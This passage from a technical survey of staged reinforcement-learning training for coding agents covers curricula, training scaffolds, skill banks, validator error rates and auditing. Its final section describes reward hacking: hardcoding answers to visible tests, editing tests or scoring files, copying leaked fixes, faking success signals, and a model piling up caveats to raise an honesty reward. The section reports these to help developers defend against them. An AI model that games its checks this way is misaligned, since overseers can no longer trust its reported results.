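The calculation also assumes that the way an agent passes one part doesn't affect its chances on the next. The store that saves its data only at shutdown breaks this assumption, because it passes the disk stage but makes crash recovery harder. Thirteen attempts is the average number needed to pass each part once, and learning to pass them reliably takes many more.

### When stages cost less than direct training

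Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, put this argument in general terms. Let *N*(π′ | π) be the number of samples needed to turn model π into model π′ with a given precision. A curriculum takes the starting model π<sub>0</sub> through intermediate models π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub> and so on to the target π<sub>L</sub>. It uses fewer samples than direct training if and only if

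*N*(π<sub>1</sub> | π<sub>0</sub>) + *N*(π<sub>2</sub> | π<sub>1</sub>) + … + *N*(π<sub>L</sub> | π<sub>L−1</sub>) < *N*(π<sub>L</sub> | π<sub>0</sub>)

This is true by definition, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to use stages without first estimating the resources each approach needs. A sufficient condition is more informative. If direct training needs *C*<sup>L</sup> units of resources and each of the *L* stages needs only about *C*, the curriculum reduces the total by a factor of about *C*<sup>L</sup>/(*LC*). For the four-part task, *C* = 3.3 and *L* = 4, so the factor is about 9. As tasks get longer, the resources needed grow exponentially for direct training but roughly linearly with the number of stages for the curriculum.

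Bu and colleagues then prove that a simplified language model meets the condition. The model solves a problem by making *k* choices in a row, each from about *d* options that are equally likely at first, and the validator checks only the final answer. Direct training needs at least on the order of *d*<sup>2k+2</sup> samples, while staged training needs at most on the order of (*k* + 1)*d*<sup>2</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. The curriculum can either start with short chains of choices and lengthen them, or supply most of a correct solution and remove one step at a time.

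One experiment compared two curricula with direct training on a small puzzle. The model had to find three secret positions in a row of eight binary digits and work out whether those positions held an odd number of ones. Both curricula converged with 76 samples, while direct training needed about 1.6 million. A theorem gives a similar result for a model with fixed weights that searches for the right chain of choices. In the same puzzle, staged search used 1,410 validator queries and direct search used 251,410.

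These gaps come partly from the order of the material and partly from the extra information the staged learner gets. It is told whether its intermediate answers are correct, and in the second kind of curriculum it also gets part of the solution. The proof also assumes that the model can already carry out each operation and only has to learn which one to choose. The lower bound for direct training applies to plain gradient descent, and a method that exploits the puzzle's structure could solve it with far fewer samples.

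Staging doesn't save attempts when one part accounts for nearly all the difficulty. If three parts always succeed and the fourth succeeds 0.81% of the time, the staged route takes 126 attempts and the direct route takes 123. Staging also doesn't save attempts when a stage teaches something the next stage doesn't need, because the agent then uses attempts on both.

The results with an actual language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, are much less dramatic than the theorem. Bu and colleagues trained it on three kinds of problem and averaged its success rate over budgets of 1 to 256 attempts per problem:

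| Problems | No stages | Longer and longer chains | Fewer and fewer hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a number by arithmetic) | 36.0% | 40.5% | 42.6% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Blocksworld (plan how to stack blocks) | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.2% |

The hint curriculum did best on Countdown but lost 2.5 points on MATH. It also cut success on the easiest Blocksworld problems from 48.2% to 28.9%, a drop that isn't visible in the average. These results come from one small model and three kinds of problem, so they are weak evidence about ordering in general. Other experiments test ordering more directly.

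### Help for an agent that never passes

If the developer has divided the task and still no rollout passes, they can help the agent during training so that some rollouts pass and GRPO can compare them with the failures.

In *Agent-RLVR*, Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to repair software. The agent first attempts each repair alone, and unit tests check the result. For each failed attempt, the system writes guidance, such as a plan for the repair or an explanation of the error, based on information from the environment. The agent tries again with this guidance, and the same tests check the new attempt. The model first learns to imitate successful attempts, then goes through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two attempts more likely and the worse one less likely. DPO works on stored attempts, so the agent doesn't have to produce new ones after every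 change to the weights.

After training, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct solved 22.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, at the first attempt, up from 9.4%. It solved 27.8% when a reward model trained on the same data was added at test time. The 13-point gain comes from the whole training procedure, including the imitation. The starting point was low by current standards. In a 2026 test on 150 of the same issues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about half as many parameters, solved 57% without any such training.

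AutoScaffold uses a teacher model, GPT-5.5 with fixed weights, to write the help during training. Every ten training steps, the teacher reviews the student's recent rollouts. It can request success rates for each task type, read single attempts, or compare all the attempts at one task. It then writes short strategies for the task types where the student is struggling. For example, one task type in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, requires the student to put two objects in the same place. The student often placed the first object and then picked it up again, so the teacher added a strategy for finding and placing the second.

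A strategy based on a few failures may not suit other tasks of the same type, so the system tests each new strategy on tasks held back from training. It uses the tasks' own checks to compare the student's success with the new strategy, with the current one and with none. The teacher, a language model, then uses these results to decide what to keep. All the rollouts in a group get the same help, so GRPO never compares a rollout that had help with one that had none.

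Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the household tasks and always tested it without help:

| Version | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Full method | 93.9% |
| Training without any help | 86.7% |
| Strategies in every group | 86.0% |
| Teacher reads only a fixed sample of failures | 85.3% |
| New strategies go into use untested | 79.8% |
| A ready-made set of strategies, never revised | 78.6% |

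Four of the five alternatives did worse than both the full method and training with no help. Using untested strategies lowered the score by 14 points, probably because a bad strategy affects every task of its type for ten steps before the teacher can correct it. The figure for training without help comes from an earlier paper, so the full method's 7.2-point lead over it is less certain than the gaps between AutoScaffold's own versions.

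A second experiment supports revising the help. Zhang and colleagues took the student from several points in training and trained it for 20 more steps with the revised strategies, the old ones, or none. The revised strategies gave the best result each time.

The gains were smaller in programming than in these household tasks. Qwen3-8B learned to write kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. The share of tasks for which it wrote at least one correct kernel in three attempts rose from 59% to 63% on the simplest level, from 50% to 54% on the next, and from 32% to 33% on the hardest.

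### Why the help has to go

The student that saw strategies in every group scored 7.9 points lower than the one that saw them in at most half. The same teacher wrote the strategies in the same way, so the difference comes from how much the student practised without them. GRPO makes successful behaviour more likely in response to the prompt the model received. If that prompt always contains a hint, training never directly rewards the model for succeeding without it, and the skill may not carry over to prompts without one.

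Too much help also removes the learning signal it was meant to create. A hint that raises the pass rate from 0.81% to 30% makes nearly every group useful, but one that raises it to 99% leaves only about 8% of groups useful.

AutoScaffold's teacher starts reducing the help for a type of task once the student passes more than half of its unaided attempts. In one run, the teacher's strategies began as complete procedures. After 50 steps, when the student had improved, the teacher removed most of them, and it later added short reminders about the remaining errors. In mathematics, where the teacher gave partial solutions, the share of each reference solution it revealed did not fall steadily, averaging 28.7% at the start, 33.7% at step 100 and 26.7% at the end. The student was still getting hints when training stopped, but it took the final test without them.

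*Generative World Models of Tasks* (Hill, 2025) recommends the same gradual withdrawal of help for robot soccer, where the environment would at first divide the game into smaller goals for the players. This is a proposal for designing environments, however, and the evidence for withdrawing help from language models comes mainly from the experiments above.

For the crash-recovery stage, a developer could give half the groups a reminder to force each log entry to disk before confirming the write. The other half would get no reminder, so the developer could measure how often the agent does this unaided. Once it does so in most of those attempts, the developer can remove the reminder.

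### Learning with fixed weights

Developers can't always change a model's weights, because they may have access to it only through a provider or have too little hardware to train it. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (Iscan, 2026) describes a system that keeps the model fixed and learns which past material to put in its prompt. The system ran on a laptop with Qwen3-4B, a small model that had up to three attempts to write each Python program.

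The validator checks syntax, undefined names, the required interface, imports, a trial run and finally behaviour, and stops at the first failure. The system stores every attempt, passed or failed, with its code and the validator's report, because a record of an old error can help with a new one. It extracts functions only from programs that pass, replaces their local names with standard ones and adds the functions to a skill library.

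Before each attempt, a small controller chooses what to show the model. It can pick an earlier attempt that failed in the same way, one with a similar code structure, a skill, a mixture of these, or nothing. It gives each option *a* a score:

*U*(*a*) = θ<sub>a</sub><sup>T</sup>φ + α√(φ<sup>T</sup>*M*<sub>a</sub><sup>−1</sup>φ)

φ is a list of 16 numbers that describe the situation, such as the number of the attempt and the type of the last failure. θ<sub>a</sub> holds what the controller has learned about the option's value from earlier rewards. *M*<sub>a</sub> records the situations in which it has tried the option, so the second term is large for an option that it has seldom tried in similar circumstances. The factor α sets how much the controller favours such experiments. After each attempt, the validator's result updates these estimates, and some of the credit goes to choices made earlier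 in the same repair.

The retrieved code is only a suggestion. A new program has to pass all the checks even if it consists largely of stored skills. But functions that the tests never ran can still enter the library, so a validator's mistakes can spread to later tasks.

On three difficult tasks with three runs each, the system passed 8 of 9 runs, while a version in which the model only revised its own code passed none. The gap is large, but the trial was very small. On a broader set of 11 tasks with one run each, the system passed 11 and the other version passed 10. Iscan also tried an extension that kept the whole controller and added repair suggestions, and it passed none of the nine difficult runs. The extra material in the prompt may have confused the small model, although one of those runs ended in a software error. Iscan didn't test removing the memory, the skills or the controller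 separately, so the results don't show which of them helped. Anyone repeating the trial should empty the memory between runs of the same task, since a stored solution would make the next run easier.

### Training a model to manage the skills

Iscan's rules for what to store are fixed. In *CODESKILL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second, smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write and maintain a bank of skills, which are written instructions for the coding agent. The agent is based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and its weights do not change. Some skills cover a whole kind of task, such as locating a fault in a repository. Others apply when a particular event occurs, such as a certain error message.

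The manager first imitates examples from GPT-5.4-mini and then trains with GRPO in three phases. In the first, it learns to extract skills from records of the agent's work. The second adds revision, where it improves existing skills using new or failed attempts. The third adds maintenance, where it decides whether to add a new skill to the bank, merge it with a similar one or drop it. The phases come in this order because the manager needs extracted skills before it can revise them, and a collection of extracted and revised skills before it can maintain the bank.

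A skill can read well and still be useless, so the reward depends partly on what happens when the agent uses it:

*R* = λ*R*<sub>Q</sub> + *R*<sub>A</sub>(*V*<sub>with</sub> − *V*<sub>without</sub>)

*R*<sub>Q</sub> is a language model's rating of the skill's quality, and λ is its weight. The *V* terms are the validator's score for a run with the skill and the average score for runs without it. *R*<sub>A</sub> is the language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of whether the agent followed the skill. Suppose the agent passes a task in one of four runs without the skill and then passes with it. The improvement is 0.75, and if *R*<sub>A</sub> is 0.8, this adds 0.6 to the skill's weighted quality rating. If the agent ignored the skill and passed anyway, *R*<sub>A</sub> is close to zero and the skill gets almost no credit for the pass. The reward therefore depends on a language model's judgment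 as well as the validator.

The agent's average pass rate over the benchmarks was 29.3% without skills, 34.5% with a manager that had only imitated the examples, 35.3% with GPT-5.4-mini managing the skills from fixed instructions, and 40.4% with the trained manager. The skills also raised the pass rate from 25.9% to 36.5% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks not used in the manager's training. When GPT-5.4-mini served as the coding agent, the average rose from 21.8% to 31.6%, so what the manager had learned was not specific to one model.

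These figures come from an agent that had already practiced on similar tasks. Li and colleagues built the skill bank in two passes over the test tasks before the final test. They excluded skills learned from the task being tested, but the agent could still use skills learned from the other test tasks. A developer whose agent starts with an empty bank and sees each task only once should expect weaker results at first.

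Li and colleagues also compared versions of the finished system with fewer operations. Extraction alone gave an average of 37.9%, adding revision raised it to 39.5%, and adding maintenance raised it to 40.4% while cutting the bank from 1,252 skills to 676. Most of the benefit therefore came from having skills at all. The comparison didn't vary the order of training, so it doesn't show whether training in three phases worked better than teaching all the operations together.

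## When validators pass wrong code or reject right code

The validator's verdict determines what training reinforces and whether the agent advances to the next stage. If the verdict is wrong, the model learns the wrong lesson or the agent advances with faulty code. In a false pass, the validator accepts wrong work, and in a false rejection, it rejects correct work. Even without cheating, a program with a bug can pass a thin set of tests, and a correct program can fail a test for a requirement that wasn't in the instructions.

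### The two error rates

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, measures each kind of error against a different group of submissions. In the form of conditional probabilities, the rates are:

false-pass rate *a* = P(pass | wrong)

false-rejection rate *b* = P(fail | correct)

A developer looking at a pass wants to know something else, which is how likely the accepted work is to be correct. That also depends on *q*, the share of all submissions that are correct:

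P(correct | pass) = *q*(1 − *b*) / (*q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*a*)

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 submissions and 20% of them are correct. The validator passes 10% of the wrong ones and refuses 5% of the correct ones. It then accepts 190 of the 200 correct programs and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so only 190 of the 270 passes, about 70%, are correct. With the same validator and other agents, the result changes a great deal:

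| Share of submissions that are correct | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 60% | 93% |

A pass is therefore the weakest evidence that code is correct on a hard stage, where the agent rarely succeeds. Cutting the false-pass rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of passing code that is correct from 70% to 96%, while eliminating false rejections would raise it only to 71%.

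False rejections block progress. A validator that occasionally rejects correct work wastes some of the agent's attempts, but if one of its tests rejects all correct work, the agent can never pass the stage. Suppose each stage has an independent 5% chance of containing such a test. A six-stage curriculum then has a 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 26% chance of being impassable, and a ten-stage curriculum has a 40% chance. A long run of failures looks the same in the agent's record whether the test is broken or the agent is too weak.

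### How often tests accept wrong work

Most public training sets for coding agents consist of real software issues, each with tests and a reference fix. The standard check, as in *FeatureArc*, is that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 21,099 tasks from three such sets, and 17,861 passed. They then gave a coding agent the reference fix, the tests and a shell, and had it write plausible wrong fixes and run the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks, 30% of those that had passed the check, a wrong fix earned the full reward.

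One of these issues asks for a class called EnumMeta to be renamed EnumType. According to Snowflake, the company behind the study, the line "EnumType = EnumMeta" passes all 20 tests, although it only adds a second name without renaming the class. Such gaps are common because people usually write tests for a finished fix to catch later breakage, and have little reason to think about other, wrong fixes.

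*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows that the share of tasks found to accept a wrong fix depends on which model searches for one. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix in 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 57.8% of the tasks, or in 32.0% when it couldn't see part of the reference fix. In R2E-Gym, one of the sets that Liu and colleagues audited, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks had this weakness. Other papers still quote 25–28.5% from an earlier version of Rajan's audit, which included three tasks where the only passing patch was the correct fix.

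A patch that behaves differently from the reference may be a valid alternative. The 57.8% falls to 21.8% if only differences on inputs that the issue describes are counted.

All these figures count tasks whose tests have a hole. Rajan estimated a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, from 873 patches in an existing coding agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case that the issue described, and a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Further reviews by models put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. For R2E-Gym's training data, the first review gave 5.4%. No person checked the labels, so these estimates are rough. They are still much lower than the share of tasks with holes, which makes sense because ordinary attempts miss most of the holes that a deliberate search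 finds. A weaker agent would probably produce more wrong patches and so more false passes.

### Correct work with side effects

An agent can do everything the user asked and also change something else. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) hand-edited correct runs from these two agent benchmarks and submitted the results to the benchmarks' own validators.

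AppWorld simulates everyday apps. In one task, the agent must request payment from each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received two requests, and the run still passed. The tests checked that old requests had not changed and matched each new request to a coworker, but did not count the new requests. Duplicate writes passed in all six tasks built from two templates, this one and another about a song queue. Adding a count check to each template caught all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.

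WorkArena has agents fill in business forms in a web browser. Its validator passed all 36 runs in which Abrich filled in a field that the task didn't mention. A script on the page was supposed to flag such changes, but submitting the form loaded a new page, which erased the flag. When the validator also ran after every field, it caught some of the changes, but none in the eight runs where the extra field was a text or reference field filled in last.

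Abrich found no false passes among the edits that left out requested work or entered a wrong value. The validators were good at checking for the requested change but poor at catching unrequested ones. Abrich designed the edits after reading the validators' code, so the counts prove that validators can miss such changes but don't show how often agents make them. They do occur in AppWorld's own baseline results, where 29 failed runs contain the same payment request twice.

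### How often tests refuse correct work

OpenAI audited two widely used sets of coding tasks in 2026 and found tests that rejected correct solutions. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it recommended replacing that benchmark with SWE-bench Pro. According to Rajan, the audit had found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions. Faulty tests make tasks look hard, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower.

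The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, also had problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. The benchmark's maintainers then repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempt 100 tasks from the repaired version, once with the tests visible and once without, and found that wrong patches still passed in 23 of them.

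*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, predicts which error to expect from what the validator checks and who wrote it. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as "0.5" when the key contains "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers, 38.5% were correct. Unit tests mostly err by passing wrong code, because they cover too few cases. Tests written by a language model are an exception, since they often reject the reference solution.

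### Whether the errors harm training

Some evidence suggests that training can tolerate many wrong verdicts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs. With probability *p*, they inverted every test result in a group of rollouts, and they redrew the errors each time a problem came up. The average validation reward stayed within one percentage point of the error-free result at the tested error rates up to 20%, fell by about two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the measured loss at 20%, where the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Others cite the study for a tolerance of up to 15%, but its current version gives no general threshold.

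The mathematics explains why this kind of error does little harm. Inverting a whole group turns each rollout's advantage *A* into −*A*. Over many encounters, the average is

(1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*

At an error rate of 20%, the signal is 0.6*A*, which is weaker than the true signal but still points in the right direction. Errors that inverted single rollouts or single test results seemed to do more damage than errors that inverted whole groups. At a rate of 10%, Qwen3-8B finished with a reward of 0.883 when errors inverted whole groups, 0.863 when they inverted single rollouts, and 0.852 when they inverted single test results, compared with 0.884 without errors. The single-rollout and single-test figures come from only two runs each.

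A similar rule covers validators with different rates for the two errors, provided that an error depends only on whether the work is correct. Correct work then passes with probability 1 − *b* and wrong work with probability *a*, so the difference in average reward is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

In the example with 1,000 submissions, *J* = 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85. Only 70% of the passes are correct, but training averages over many verdicts, so it still keeps 85% of the difference between right and wrong work. A gate that opens on a single pass does no averaging, so one mistaken pass can open it.

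Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, objects that real tests repeat the same errors. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time that program appears, so the errors don't average out and training keeps rewarding the model for the same mistake. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled experiments leave out such persistent errors.

Zhang measured the effect in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main analysis and the size of a meaningful loss before the data came in. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python problems from MBPP. One version was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about 105 additional tests per problem, which replaced the originals. Everything else was the same, and each version was trained five times for 400 steps. Zhang then scored both on 292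 other problems with the larger kind of test set.

The model trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained on the weak tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The upper end of that interval, the largest plausible loss from weak tests, was well below Zhang's limit of 1.5 points. During training, however, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward, which made the model look better than it was.

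Counting every rewarded program that the additional tests rejected overstates the number of false passes. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and found that 47.6% were wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as faulty additional tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The share of false passes among rewarded programs did not grow during training, and untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. One reason may be that GRPO gives true and false passes in the same group the same reward, so it can push the model towards wrong code only when every pass in a group is false. This happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass.

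Two other small models showed the same general pattern. An exploratory analysis found a 1.6-point advantage for stronger tests on the held-out problems whose original tests were weak, but most of it came from five problems and it did not clearly replicate. The main result rules out a large loss under these conditions but provides little evidence about larger models or longer training. Both versions improved by only 2.3–2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems, which left little room for a gap between them.

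*Arctic-SWE* found larger effects with an agent that repairs real software. In the more informative of two experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original weak tests and once with stronger ones. After 200 steps, the agent trained on the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the problems in their version of SWE-bench Verified. The other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps, though it appeared to master more of its training tasks. By step 250 it passed all eight rollouts on 40.9% of them, against 29.0% with stronger tests. Since the tasks were identical, the difference must come from the tests.

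The other experiment tested filtering. At all five checkpoints, an agent trained on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit beat one trained on 7,500 that had failed it, by 1.3 to 7.5 points according to Snowflake. The full audit also rejected tasks with overly strict or irrelevant tests or a faulty reference fix, which brought the total rejected to about 58% of the 17,861 tasks. Since the comparison group contained only rejected tasks, a developer who filters an ordinary mixture should expect a smaller gain. Most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* used one run per version, which weakens both results.

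The same study also shows that a persistent false pass can disrupt training at a late stage. The agent sometimes wrote malformed commands, which the surrounding software repaired and ran. If the final code was correct, the malformed commands were rewarded too. Training on a small set of 160 tasks went well until the 42nd epoch, when formatting errors appeared and performance began to collapse. Performance did not collapse when the validator also checked the raw text of each command.

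These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of a validator's errors affects training more than their frequency does. Random errors usually just slow learning. Persistent errors that the model can't learn to trigger have limited effects or gradually reduce accuracy, while those it can learn to trigger may stop progress or cause a collapse. The errors from Zhang's weak tests are among those with limited effects. The gains in *Arctic-SWE* suggest that such errors do more harm when the tasks are long and the model has more to learn, but nobody has varied those factors one at a time. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of validators for long agent tasks in the literature up to September 2026, so *Arctic-SWE* is early evidence. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model.

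### How to audit a validator

When a stage fails during construction, the developer first has to find out what is at fault. Ge, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGym*, turned skills written by people into 2,756 training tasks. They sorted the failures that occurred along the way into four groups. The examples here apply them to the key-value store:

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Environment error | The container lacks a library that the store needs | The reference solution doesn't build |
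| Checker error | The validator expects an error message that the instructions never specify | A correct store fails |
| Difficulty mismatch | The stage combines storage on disk with crash recovery | The reference passes, but no rollout does |
| Weak skill dependency | The agent recovers data without using the lesson on logs | It passes as often without the lesson |

The last row matters only if a stage is meant to teach something specific. Ge and colleagues tested it by running an agent with and without the skill. The agent passed 1,081 of the tasks only when it had the skill. They kept the other tasks too, under a different label, if the validator worked and at least one solution had passed.

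**Running the reference solutions** catches the impassable stages in the six-stage calculation. The reference must run under the same restrictions the agent will face. Liu and colleagues cut off network access, then dropped the SWE-bench Verified tasks whose reference fixes could no longer pass. As in the crash-recovery example, a second correct solution with a different design should pass too.

**Developers can test a validator by running deliberately wrong programs.** Abrich's edits are a good model for these. The developer takes a correct solution and leaves out a step, changes a value, repeats an action, or adds a change that nobody requested. For the store, the added change might be a write to "colour" that also alters "color". A separate check of the final state should confirm that the edited version is wrong, because in 33 of the 39 AppWorld runs that passed with a repeated action,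 the repetition had added no new data. Language models are also unreliable at writing wrong programs. When Rajan's attacker couldn't see the reference fix, 31% of its supposedly wrong patches that passed were the reference fix itself.

Testing a validator on a few wrong programs can't show that its error rate is low, even if it rejects them all. If a validator rejects all eight wrong stores from the crash-recovery example, its false-pass rate on similar programs could still be as high as 31%, because a validator with that rate would reject all eight about 5% of the time. With 30 programs, the same calculation gives about 10%. These estimates apply to the agent's code only if the test programs resemble the wrong programs the agent will write.

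**Fuzzing the validator.** Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs, which for a validator are submissions. Ray's method starts with a few tasks and generates faulty answers by making known changes, so the correct label for each answer is known in advance. An ordinary validator and a strict one judge every answer, and the answers that only the ordinary one accepts show where it needs work. The system then alters those answers further to check whether the flaw extends beyond one example.

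Ray tried this on simple validators with deliberate faults. The one for code accepted a program if it merely printed the expected text, and it passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Checking the returned value instead reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. For commands in a structured data format, the number of false passes among 500 wrong commands fell step by step:

| Check added | False passes |
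|---|---|
| Required fields only | 437 |
| Name of the tool | 374 |
| Values of the arguments | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Exact format, with no surrounding text | 0 |

The zeros apply only to the cases Ray generated. A low false-pass rate can also be misleading. One existing validator accepted none of 80 wrong commands only because it couldn't parse any of them, and it would presumably have rejected correct commands in the same format. The developer should therefore include correct submissions in every fuzzing run and count submissions the validator can't parse separately from those it rejects for their content.

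**Strengthening the tests.** Each new test must pass on the reference solution, fail on the wrong program that prompted it, and follow from the instructions. Using rules like these, Liu and colleagues repaired 4,909 of the 5,351 weak test sets. Running the tests matters more than reading them. A language model wrote repair tests for Rajan, and 61.9% of them failed on the reference fix. In a version without that check, a second model judged seven of eight tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

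Rajan also found a fault in the audit software that could easily occur elsewhere. When part of a patch didn't fit the code, the script dropped that part without reporting an error and tested the rest. An audit should stop if it can't apply a patch completely, because otherwise it tests different code from what the patch's author wrote.

**The audit has to be repeated.** A stronger test can reject correct code, so the reference solutions and wrong programs have to go through the validator after every change. The validator also has to be checked again during training, since the agent's mistakes change as it improves. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own output at the start and end of training. In one study they cite, a validator without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one.

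Developers with many stages can repair the worst validators first. Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count predicted well which problems would produce false passes during training. On the problems it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the study, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false passes.

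### Errors that carry over between stages

When tasks are separate, a false pass affects the training signal from one task. When every stage adds to the same program, a false pass also leaves a fault in the code that later stages build on. Suppose each gate in a six-stage curriculum opens on the first pass, and 70% of first passes are correct, as in the example with 1,000 submissions. If the errors are independent and nothing catches them later, the chance that all six accepted stages are correct is 0.70<sup>6</sup>, or about 12%. With a false-pass rate of 1% instead of 10%, that chance is about 78%.

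Later validators will catch some of these faults, but often report them misleadingly. Suppose the validator for stage 2 of the key-value store never tests an empty value, and the agent's code drops empty values when it saves to disk. In stage 3, the agent writes a correct recovery log. The random crash test includes an empty value, which is missing after the restart, so the validator reports that recovery has failed. The agent may rewrite good recovery code while the fault stays in the saving code. The false pass at stage 2 looks to the agent like a false rejection of its stage 3 code. In *FeatureArc*, agents rarely noticed an inherited fault even without a misleading message.

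The developer can separate these cases with two runs. If the reference solution fails stage 3, the validator is at fault. If it passes, the developer can run the failing input on the code accepted at stage 2, without killing the store. A failure there suggests that the fault lies in the earlier stage. After adding the missing test to stage 2, the developer should run it on every saved version and return to the last one that passes. Reverting the code does not change the model, so if training has already rewarded the faulty code, the developer may also need to restore an earlier copy of the weights.

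Early validators need the most careful audit because a false rejection at stage 1 blocks everything that follows, and a false pass there can spoil the work of five later stages.

When the stages are separate tasks, a model can also lose the ability to solve a task it correctly passed. *Arctic-SWE* stopped training on a task once all eight rollouts had passed. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a sample of these retired tasks earned an average reward of 0.95 at step 350 but only 0.85 at step 500. The training record barely showed this decline because it still counted the tasks as solved. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 8.6 points in the 200 steps after its peak. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks with the same settings stayed at 0.97 on its retired tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to keep old skills while learning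 new ones. A gate that never rechecks old stages can't detect this kind of loss, even if its validator makes no errors.

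## How agents game validators, and what limits it

Reward hacking doesn't require an intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a pass. It can even produce correct code. For example, an agent that finds and copies the finished fix for a bug will pass every test, but training then rewards it for finding answers rather than for repairing software.

### Four routes to an unearned pass

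If the agent can read the tests, it can write code that works for those inputs and no others. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that had to work on any list of numbers. The two visible tests required 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9. The model's code returned those answers for those two lists and 0 for every other list.

An agent that can edit the tests or scoring code can make the validator accept anything. It can also leave the validator unchanged and alter the problem, for instance by replacing a target number with one it can reach.

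Some agents look for an existing solution they can access. Developers often build a task by copying a public software project and resetting it to the state before a fix. Unless they clean the copy, its stored history, build files and caches may still contain that fix. An agent with internet access may also find the fix online. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of language models, describes an agent that installed a newer release of the package it had to repair and read the fix there.

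Finally, the validator may rely on a signal that the agent can produce without doing the work. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists programs that stop early and report success. Scores from a language model can have the same weakness. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team trained a model to build web pages. When the judge received only screenshots and source code, the model learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that operated the pages in a browser avoided this. Anthropic had a similar problem with a reward meant to encourage honesty, according to a Spanish news report, Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026). Its model Mythos Preview learned to pile up caveats because they raised its score, and the company went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier.

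All four routes could exist in the key-value store:

| What the agent exploits | How it might look in the store | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | The store returns "blue" for "colour" because the sample test expects it, and saves nothing | Hidden tests with fresh values |
| Editable scoring files | The validator uses the restart script in the agent's folder, and the agent's version never stops the store | The validator's own copy, out of the agent's reach |
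| Leftover solutions | A cache still holds the reference store from the day the developer tested the stage | A clean environment without network access |
| Signals unrelated to the work | The validator accepts any program that reports success when it ends | A check of the stored values themselves |

### How often models take these routes

Models can find exploits in many tasks when told to look for them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which researchers told three leading models to find exploits in 1,860 command-line tasks without showing them the validators' code. The models succeeded in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, they succeeded in 47 of 89 tasks. They often found several exploits for one task, so fixing one could leave others open.

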